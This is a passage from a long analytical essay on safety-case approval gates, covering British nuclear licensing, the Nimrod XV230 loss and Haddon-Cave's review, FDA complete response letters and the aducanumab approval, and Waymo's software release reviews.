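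A tidy diagram can also make a weak argument look strong, because an arrow shows that a test supports a claim but not how well. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the Nimrod accident, warned engineers about GSN in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He had seen drawings that were yards long, and thought people found false comfort in their complexity. He also worried that an author who starts by drawing "the system is safe" at the top will look only for material that supports it. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) has since addressed part of this problem by adding a "dialectic" extension for drawing counter-arguments into the tree.

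### Hold points at British nuclear sites

Nobody in Britain may operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence. This rule comes from a 1965 law that gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. ONR must be satisfied with the safety case and the site's suitability before it grants a licence, and its Chief Nuclear Inspector makes the decision, according to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*.

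The licensee, the company that holds the licence, writes the safety case and bears the main legal responsibility for safety. The licensee's central task is to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means it must adopt every safety measure unless the cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A licensee that meets a numerical target must still make any further improvement that is reasonable.

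Each licence has 36 standard conditions, one of which requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The regulator can also use the conditions to create legally binding hold points. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to inspectors, the regulator formally tells the licensee not to continue with an activity until the regulator issues a legal document called a Consent. For example, it can require the licensee to submit a safety case and wait for a Consent before starting up a new plant.

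The safety case changes from stage to stage. At the design stage it contains mostly claims, principles and statements of intent, because there is little to test. By the time a plant is ready to operate, the regulator expects far more detail and evidence. Each version must also record the assumptions made about later stages, including how the company will dismantle the plant. Gatekeepers therefore don't have to demand proof years before anyone could provide it, and the promises stay on record for the next gate.

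Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station in Suffolk, shows how the process works after a refusal. In 2022 the regulator refused to grant its site licence because two matters were unresolved, the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence* described these grounds as financial and legal rather than technical. Once the company had resolved both matters, the regulator reassessed only those areas and checked that changes since 2022 had not undermined its other findings. Its statement, in BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*, adds that the licence did not permit nuclear construction to begin, which would need separate permission.

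### When a safety case is not good enough

A regulator that finds a safety case inadequate withholds permission and explains what is missing. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety*, THIS Institute's summary of research on hospitals, describes a regulator that either grants a licence or asks for further assessments or safeguards. A request for assessments means the result was inconclusive, while a request for safeguards is a REVISE. The regulator rarely refuses permanently, because the company can normally return with a better case, and projects more often end because the company gives up.

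Some safety cases are not ready for a verdict. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors about submissions full of analysis that never state what the analysis is supposed to prove, and suggests that they might wait to assess such a case until the company has established the main claims. If faults recur, inspectors should find out what is wrong with the way the company produces its safety cases instead of correcting one document after another.

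Thiokol's engineers would have recognised the problems that the regulator lists as common in safety cases. In some safety cases, experts' judgements always favour the existing design. In others, authors play down a difficulty or defer it to future work with no firm date. The regulator advises inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", a rule that NASA's managers reversed on the evening before the Challenger launch.

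A company might argue that the country needs a plant's electricity, or that delay would create risks elsewhere. Under the same guidance, the regulator asks companies to state such reasons separately from the argument that risks are ALARP. It may take them into account when it decides, even if the risk is not as low as it could be, in effect granting an open waiver.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230, the first Nimrod delivered, was flying a routine mission over Helmand in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air when a fire broke out low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system. XV230 exploded, and all 14 people aboard died. It was the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since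 the Falklands War of 1982.

The government asked Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In the executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer installed a duct for very hot air, and in about 1979 its successor added another duct for a cooling unit. Permanent equipment for refuelling in mid-air was added in about 1989. Together these changes meant that escaping fuel could reach a duct that was at around 400 degrees.

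Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, but he could only rank the possible sources of that fuel. He thought an overflow during refuelling most likely, followed by a leak from a coupling. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, responded to the review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. There is some truth in this, but a competent safety case would have had to deal with fuel reaching the duct from any source.

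Nimrod fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were a warning, but people became used to them, much as NASA became used to damaged O-rings. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, while work on the safety case was still going on. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Hazard H73

In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. The Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years, so its safety case had to be written retrospectively, for a design that nobody was going to redo. The work had begun in 2001. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, the customer, carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

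BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of them, the company only vaguely recommended further work. Its engineers had listed the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct as hazard H73, but they never assessed it properly and left it both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. In his later speech, he recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

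The project team then classified H73, one of the remaining risks, as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called flawed and unrealistic. This was arguably worse than leaving the hazard open, because later readers could not see that work remained and had no reason to look at it again.

### Why nobody who approved it noticed

Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case and supervised that person poorly. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check them, and it departed from its own safety plan.

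QinetiQ should have caught what the project team missed. It sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions there. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the project team had not properly appointed it as the independent safety adviser.

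Each signature made the next one easier to give. BAE Systems could point to a customer who had accepted its work, and the project team could point to QinetiQ, an independent adviser that had raised no objection. But neither the team nor QinetiQ had compared the conclusion with the list of hazards, so neither provided the check it appeared to. In gate terms, the file was inconclusive on H73, and the gatekeepers recorded a PASS without reading it.

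RAF crews and engineers at Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were the most likely to have noticed problems with the safety case, because they knew how the aircraft leaked and how it was used. But they took no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

Cost cuts and reorganisation explain part of the neglect. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation was under orders to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years, while repeated restructuring distracted staff from safety. A 1998 Nimrod report had already warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten safe standards. This account resembles Vaughan's explanation of Challenger. But Haddon-Cave did not think organisational pressure excused everyone. He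 also criticised ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two senior officers who had run the logistics organisation.

BAE hid open hazards at the handover, and QinetiQ signed without reading the reports. These failures call for different remedies. To deter a company from hiding hazards, the customer has to check its work, and the company has to face penalties if it is caught. Catching an adviser who hasn't read the reports takes less effort. Someone could have asked QinetiQ's representative to name the five worst hazards in the case.

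### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that almost everyone involved had undermined the safety case by assuming the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They expected the safety case only to confirm this, so the work became a matter of ticking boxes.

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying provided more evidence than most new aircraft have, but most of it came from when the aircraft were younger and did less demanding work. From the late 1990s the RAF used its Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and it kept postponing their retirement because the replacement was years late. A long record without a fire is also weak evidence against a fire that needs an unlucky combination of leaking fuel and an exposed hot surface. The flying record was therefore a poor reason to leave rare hazards open, even though it was a good reason to expect few common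 ones.

Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses across the armed forces and called the result "paper safety". Project teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The consultants produced thick reports, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The reports described old aircraft as designed, leaving out decades of corrosion, repairs and wear. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the procedure, but hardly anyone checked whether the argument was sound.

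The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), which used GSN for an RAF combat aircraft, shows how easily this can happen. Its summary concluded that there was a valid safety case for continuing to fly the Tornado because staff were managing its safety in line with regulations and procedures. But following procedures does not make an aircraft safe, and a senior officer who read only that conclusion would have learned nothing about what was most likely to make a Tornado crash. The detailed arguments were in annexes, so the summary does not prove that the case was bad.

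Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases well before 2009. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote them, that staff found them unhelpful, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

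Tim Kelly, a researcher at York and one of the main developers of GSN, made his own list of safety case traps in 2008. In one that fits the Nimrod closely, the safety case contains a box with the claim that all identified hazards are under control, and cites the hazard log as proof. A reader who trusts the box never opens the log, where it may be much less clear that the hazards are under control.

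### Haddon-Cave's answer: risk cases

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he recommended keeping the method. He believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230, and he described safety cases as invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case and one risk register, kept up to date throughout its life.

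He gave six properties for a good case, with the acronym SHAPED. They correspond roughly to the faults that he had found.

| Property | What it requires | The fault it corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succinct | A short case that concentrates on the main hazards | Length that buried catastrophic hazards among trivial ones |
| Home-grown | Authors inside the organisation, with a major role for operators and maintainers | Consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft |
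| Accessible | Front-line staff can consult it | A full version on a single terminal |
| Proportionate | Effort and cost that match the risk | High bills for minor issues |
| Easy to understand | Plain language | Obscure language that discouraged questions |
| Document-lite | Little paperwork | Thick reports that nobody read |

Most of this is hard to argue with, but "home-grown" raises a problem. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator or the armed services to write the safety cases, and the regulator to own them. In the nuclear system, the company writes the case and the regulator judges it. A military regulator that owned the safety case would be judging its own work. Writing cases in-house is useful because it returns knowledge to the people who work with the aircraft, but someone outside must still be able to reject the case.

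He also wanted to replace the Ministry's official definition, a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe", with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". His version is shorter and more realistic, since no aircraft is completely safe. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly argued that a case should show that risks are under control and identify where more work is needed. But "confirmation" is an unfortunate word. A person who sets out to confirm that risks are under control will probably conclude that they are, which is more or less what happened with the Nimrod. The nuclear regulator assumes danger until someone proves otherwise, which seems a better safeguard than either definition.

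The government accepted the need for reform. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary described to Parliament the creation of a military aviation authority and changes to how the Ministry managed airworthiness and worked with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual for people who write and review safety cases, still uses that term instead of the new name, but it has a chapter on the pitfalls that Haddon-Cave and Kelly identified. The nuclear regulator reproduces both lists in its guidance and encourages inspectors to read the original chapters.

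### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Haddon-Cave's claim that a good safety case would have saved XV230 is plausible but untestable. The Nimrod case is mixed evidence for the method, because the hazard log prompted an engineer to write down the fire risk years before the accident, but no one then acted on it despite all the paperwork. One accident can't show how often safety cases work, and successes are hard to see because repairing an aircraft in time doesn't lead to a public inquiry.

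Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at York, where GSN originated, asked in *Safety Cases* (2020) what evidence there is that the method works and which research methods could produce more. So far, the support for a method that calls for evidence consists mainly of theory and plausible argument.

Ali's thesis on oil drilling, one of the few controlled comparisons, studied six rigs before and after their owner introduced safety cases and compared them with a control group. Neither the risk of major accidents nor the risk of lesser incidents fell. Ali also surveyed 50 rig supervisors, of whom 42 replied. Most did not consider the safety case the most effective way to reduce major accident risks, but most still thought the industry needed it.

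The result on major accidents is weak evidence, because six rigs have too few of them. Suppose a rig has a major accident once in 500 years on average. Six rigs would then have one about every 83 years, or about every 167 years if safety cases halved the risk. A study lasting a few years could not detect that difference. The result on lesser incidents is stronger evidence, since those happen more often. But no regulator required these safety cases, and staff used them little. Ali therefore tested safety cases that a company wrote without any gate depending on them, and his results are roughly what the Nimrod case would lead us to expect.

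Safety cases that regulators do require are also difficult to test, because when a government makes them compulsory for a whole industry, there is no comparable group without them. Britain did this for offshore installations in 1992. Its safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* three years later (1995). That was far too soon to learn whether rare disasters had become rarer, and the regulator had an interest in the answer. Hospitals might provide a better comparison, because few of them use safety cases, but researchers have barely started there. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined the first documented attempt to use them at several sites, but a case study like this can show how staff use the method, not how many patients it saves.

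There is somewhat better evidence for safety management systems, the wider arrangements that organisations use to find and control risks. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, reviewed 19 studies with objective measures such as accidents and employees' behaviour. Several found significantly lower accident rates at organisations with certified systems, but careful organisations are also more likely to seek certification. The studies disagreed about which components made the difference, so they can't show that a written safety argument is one of them.

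Some practitioners doubt that so much effort should go into documents. A contributor to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* suggested that a day on site with an experienced inspector may reveal more. This is plausible for the Nimrod, because an engineer who knew about the fuel leaks could have looked at the hot duct and asked what would happen if fuel reached it. But a regulator cannot visit a reactor that exists only as drawings, and a site inspection will not reveal an assumption hidden in a calculation.

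Finding out whether safety cases prevent disasters would take decades, but researchers could test the reviewers much sooner. They could plant known errors in realistic safety cases, such as an open hazard that the summary describes as closed, and count how many reviewers find them. QinetiQ would have missed such errors because it had read none of the reports.

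## Medicine approval in the United States: what follows a request to revise

A company whose safety case fails can usually submit a better one, and a gate's value depends partly on what happens after that. If nearly every system that gets a REVISE verdict passes on the next attempt with little changed, the verdict only delays a PASS. The best figures on resubmission come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States.

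### The FDA's answers to an application

After its clinical trials, a company sends the FDA an application containing the results, the proposed label and details of how it will make the drug. Before evaluating the drug, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that isn't. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the company can often insist on a review anyway after an informal meeting. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports 98 refusals among 2,475 applications, or 4 percent.

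After reviewing an application, the FDA sends either an approval letter or a complete response letter. A complete response letter means that the FDA has finished its review and will not approve the application in its present form. The agency must list every specific deficiency it found and, when possible, recommend how to address them. The FDA created this letter in its rule *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008). Before that, it sent "approvable" or "not approvable" letters (FDA, 2004).

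The company then has several options.

| What the company does | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Resubmits with minor corrections, such as final labelling (Class 1) | A new review cycle of two months |
| Resubmits with anything more substantial (Class 2) | A new review cycle of six months |
| Withdraws the application | The company may apply again later, without prejudice |
| Asks for a hearing | The FDA has 60 days to approve the drug or formally refuse it and offer the hearing |
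| Nothing for a year | The FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, after giving the company 30 days to object |

The FDA must also grant any reasonable request for more time. It formally refuses a drug only if the company has asked for a hearing, so in most cases the company decides when a REVISE becomes a STOP.

The FDA can also send a complete response letter when the evidence is inconclusive. It may turn down a drug because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. Thiokol's engineers needed the same rule on the evening before the Challenger launch. A company can change a drug's dose, label or factory, but it can't alter the molecule and still have the same drug. The FDA often asks for another trial.

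### How many drugs pass later

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 drugs with new active ingredients whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved half of them, 151, at the first attempt. By the end of June 2013 it had also approved 71 of the other 151, or 47 percent, which brought the total to 222, or 73.5 percent. The median delay for those 71 was 435 days after the first negative letter, and the longest was about six and a half years.

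The FDA approved 71 of the 151 failed drugs during the study, or 47 percent, which is far too low a rate to treat a request to revise as a delayed PASS. Companies never resubmitted 64 of the drugs in that time. Among the 87 they did resubmit, the approval rate was 82 percent, so someone who saw only those drugs might well conclude that a request to revise just delays approval.

Much of that 82 percent probably comes from the companies' own choices, since a firm whose drug doesn't work has little reason to pay for another trial. Only 55 of the 87 drugs passed the second review. Another 16 passed after three or more rounds, and the remaining 16 had not passed when the study ended.

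Success rates differed greatly depending on why a drug first failed. Sacks and colleagues give the rates for drugs with only efficacy or only safety problems, and the other two rows below follow from their totals by subtraction.

| Problems at the first review | Drugs | Later approved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Both efficacy and safety | 41 | 13 | 32% |
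| Only manufacturing or labelling | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| All first-round failures | 151 | 71 | 47% |

Companies can fix problems with a factory or a label, and drugs with only those problems were nearly always approved. Some safety problems can also be managed, for example with a warning on the label, but a company can't fix a drug that doesn't work. If the FDA had only been delaying approval, the type of problem should have mattered much less. The outcome was strictest for 11 drugs whose trials had more deaths among patients taking them than among patients taking the comparison drug, none of which won approval during the study.

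Many of the deficiencies were gaps in the evidence. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose. In 20 it had measured an outcome that was not a meaningful benefit to patients, such as slower tumour growth without longer survival. Another 20 drugs worked better than a placebo but seemed inadequate compared with existing treatments. Results conflicted between measures of success for 20 drugs, and between trials or groups of patients for 17.

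The true success rate is probably somewhat above 47 percent, because companies that applied in 2012 had almost no time to resubmit before the study ended. The researchers were FDA staff classifying their own agency's decisions, and they acknowledged having no objective way to decide why a drug had failed. The figures also can't show whether the FDA was right. A drug that passes on its second attempt may have been good all along, in which case patients waited more than a year and gained only better proof.

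Repeated attempts also carry the opposite risk, that a useless drug can eventually pass by luck. At the usual statistical threshold, such a drug has about one chance in 40 of appearing better than a placebo in a single trial. Over five trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 12 percent. The FDA's rules partly guard against this by letting the agency reject an application that leaves out a study without explaining why.

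The FDA can also change what it asks for. Citeline, a trade publisher, counted 14 drugs that won approval in 2024 after more than one round of review, including five for which the FDA had sent letters requesting substantial new clinical data. One of the 14, a stem cell therapy called Ryoncil, passed its third review after its maker renegotiated the evidence it needed to provide. The change may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't judge that without reading the FDA's original request.

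### What companies said about their rejections

For a long time, the public usually couldn't read the FDA's letters requesting revisions unless the agency later approved the drug, so people had to rely on the company's announcement. In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers compared these announcements with the letters. The study covered 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*).

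The researchers divided the letters into 687 statements, each describing one deficiency, and looked for the same points in press releases. They found 93 of the statements (14 percent) there, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18 percent of the letters, and that 21 percent of the press releases matched nothing in the letter.

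The 14 percent figure makes companies look worse than they were. Karst and Torrente, who write for a blog on drug law, complained that the study offered many statistics and little context. Pink Sheet (2015) noted that press releases are much shorter than the letters and that companies did not have to give the same detail. The letters contained 11 statements on average, and a press release can leave out a minor labelling problem without misleading anyone.

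The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, but only 59 percent of the related press releases mentioned the request, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. In seven letters, the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this, according to MedPage Today (2015). Investors and patients in other trials of the same drug would want to know about the deaths.

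### Publishing the letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, citing the 2015 study as a reason. All the letters concerned products that the agency had since approved, and Wicks and Butler noted in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) that most were already public in its approval files. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly. This was the bigger change because, according to Wicks and Butler's *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025), the public had never had access to letters for unapproved products.

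Approval rates after a complete response letter can be misleading, depending on which letters are counted. *Insights from FDA complete response letters*, an analysis of about 300 letters by the consultancy RSM, found that 219 of the products, or 73 percent, later won approval. That is far above the 47 percent that Sacks and colleagues found, but most of RSM's letters came from a batch that included only approved products.

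Investors liked the FDA's policy of publishing rejection letters. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* said it had made companies more accountable for what they said about rejections. Drugmakers worried about trade secrets. In April 2026 an unnamed company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters, arguing that the practice was unlawful and that manufacturers should at least get ten days to contest each release. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reported that another company, Capricor, complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data.

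The legal objection to publishing complete response letters is serious. FDA regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential, and Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The agency has proposed changing that rule and has asked Congress for explicit authority. It stopped releasing letters in April 2026 and resumed in July. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have stopped again by November.

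A better procedure would probably meet most of the objections. In Craven (2026), *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, the legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk suggests a fixed deadline for publication and a short period in which companies can justify specific redactions. The FDA would make the final decision. If redactions made a letter unreadable, the agency would publish a neutral summary. A company could then protect its manufacturing methods without hiding that the FDA wants another trial.

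### Aducanumab: a new question after the vote

An outside regulator with legal power can still approve a product after its own advisers have rejected the main evidence for it, as the FDA did with a drug in 2021. Some people propose such a regulator for AI, and it is an obvious remedy when companies control their own gates.

Biogen tested aducanumab, its treatment for Alzheimer's disease, sold as Aduhelm, in two large trials. The drug slowed patients' decline in Study 302 but not in Study 301. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain, according to a memo by the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, Dunn (2021), *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Some news reports, including Medical Xpress' *FDA defends controversial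 Alzheimer drug* (2021), described this as a vote against approval, although the question was about the evidence from Study 302 rather than approval itself.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. The surrogate here was a reduction in amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. Yet Dunn had said at the November meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer’s disease*. The evidence had not convinced the committee on one criterion, so the FDA chose another without consulting the committee about it.

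The FDA had a substantial defence. Accelerated approval was an established legal route, and Dunn wrote that officials had discussed it earlier in the drug's development. Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre, argued in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* that the drug had clearly reduced plaques in every trial that measured them and that more than six million Americans had a disease with few treatments. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, stressed that the committee had never voted on accelerated approval and blamed the controversy on "process problems", according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*. The committee's role was only to advise, and if the FDA always had to follow its advice, the committee would in effect be making the decision.

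Most of the senior leaders at an April 2021 meeting, not just one official, supported approving Aduhelm, Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported. But the biostatisticians who had reviewed the data disagreed, according to Citeline's *Aduhelm’s ‘Complex’ Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*. Outside the agency, the leaders of the American Neurological Association concluded that the clinical evidence did not justify approval. One member of the committee resigned and called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", according to a report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project.

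The best argument against the FDA's reasoning came from Biogen's own trials. Aducanumab removed plaques in both, but patients benefited in only one, so removing plaques had not reliably predicted a benefit even for this drug. The FDA had possible explanations for the difference, and it also cited data on two other experimental drugs, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. For one of these, Eli Lilly's donanemab, the FDA sent a complete response letter in 2023 because the data were insufficient for accelerated approval. It approved the drug the next year, after Lilly submitted another trial. Donanemab's success makes the FDA's view of plaques look more plausible than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that aducanumab helped patients.

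Aducanumab received a conditional PASS, which required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial failed, the FDA "may initiate proceedings" to withdraw approval, according to FDA's *Aducanumab (marketed as Aduhelm) Information*. The condition was weak because patients could take the drug before the trial finished, and a failed trial would not have automatically removed it from sale. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial before it could confirm or rule out the benefit.

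The FDA's independence from Biogen did not prevent any of this, and some committee members thought the two had worked together too closely. Publishing the internal disagreements helped outsiders criticise the decision, but only after the agency had made it. The simplest safeguard would have been to ask the committee the new question, and the FDA had seven months between the vote and the approval to do so.

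## Self-driving cars: Waymo's release approvals and Cruise's suspended permit

Unlike a drugmaker, which needs FDA approval, a robotaxi company decides for itself whether each new version of its driving software is ready for the road, although in California it also needs state permits. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has published a detailed account of how it makes this decision and supports the process with a safety case. In October 2023, California suspended permits held by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

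### Twelve criteria and three levels of review

Waymo holds a readiness review before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the human safety driver or significantly expands the conditions in which its cars may drive. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), each verdict covers one configuration of the car for one kind of use. Approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit, for example, may not extend to faster roads. If the car isn't ready, Waymo delays the step while engineers deal with the problems, which is a REVISE outcome.

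The reviewers have to decide whether there is an "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) quotes an international standard under which a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in its context. Because nobody can measure that directly, Waymo uses acceptance criteria, each with targets for deciding whether the car meets it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria.

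| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | Whether analysts have traced hazards to their causes and reduced the risks above target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds to dangers that other road users create |
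| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows down or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injuries |
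| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, assuming the worst plausible outcome of each |
| Risk management | Whether someone has approved each remaining risk above "very low" and is resolving it on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff are watching the cars in service and can suspend them |

Each criterion has an owner, an expert who oversees the tests, recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reads all the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each round of evaluation.

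### When the criteria disagree

Waymo has no formula for judging a new release that avoids more collisions than the old one but gets stranded more often. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine such different risks in a fully quantitative way, so the board weighs the twelve results together. No criterion outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable.

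The board can also change the terms of the release by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total miles, allocating more of those miles to cities where the board is more confident in the car's performance, or starting with part of the fleet. These are strong conditions for a conditional PASS because they reduce exposure to the situations the evidence covers least well.

Waymo's papers differ somewhat on what happens when a release misses a target. The 2023 paper says a miss "will delay the approval process". The 2025 paper describes a more flexible judgement with no formal hard blocks among the twelve criteria, though a footnote says a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

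Such judgement can catch a fatal weakness that an average would hide. It can also let executives rationalize a missed target, and product executives sit on the board. Outsiders can't tell which happens more often because the 2025 paper leaves out the targets. The paper argues that companies and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose industry-wide targets, but Waymo could still publish its own.

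### Following one criterion to its verdict

Waymo has published enough about its collision avoidance testing to show how it turns a measurement into a verdict. The tests cover dangers that someone else creates, such as a driver who runs a red light or a pedestrian who jumps from the back of a delivery truck. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers stage many of these scenes on a closed track, record what the car's sensors pick up, and run each new version of the software through the recordings in simulation.

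Waymo compares its software with a mathematical model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. No real person drives like that all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when responding to another road user's mistake, so it is a fairly demanding standard.

The engineers count collisions and "serious injury events". A collision counts as a serious injury event only if the predicted chance of a serious injury reaches a threshold: 5 percent for a collision between vehicles, 10 percent for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5 percent for child pedestrians. On both counts, the software must do at least as well as the model driver in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It must also do so across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined.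 Good results with cars therefore can't offset bad results with cyclists, although good and bad results within a group can still offset each other.

Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it ran the software through more than 13,000 scenarios. The software met the criterion, but it had more simulated collisions than the previous version in one group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. The previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The model driver's collisions also changed, because its response depended on what the car did, and the gap between the software and the model driver grew by only one collision. The reviewers regarded the new behaviour as more cautious and ordered no further tests. Their decision was probably sensible, but they found the explanation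 after seeing the results, and it favoured release.

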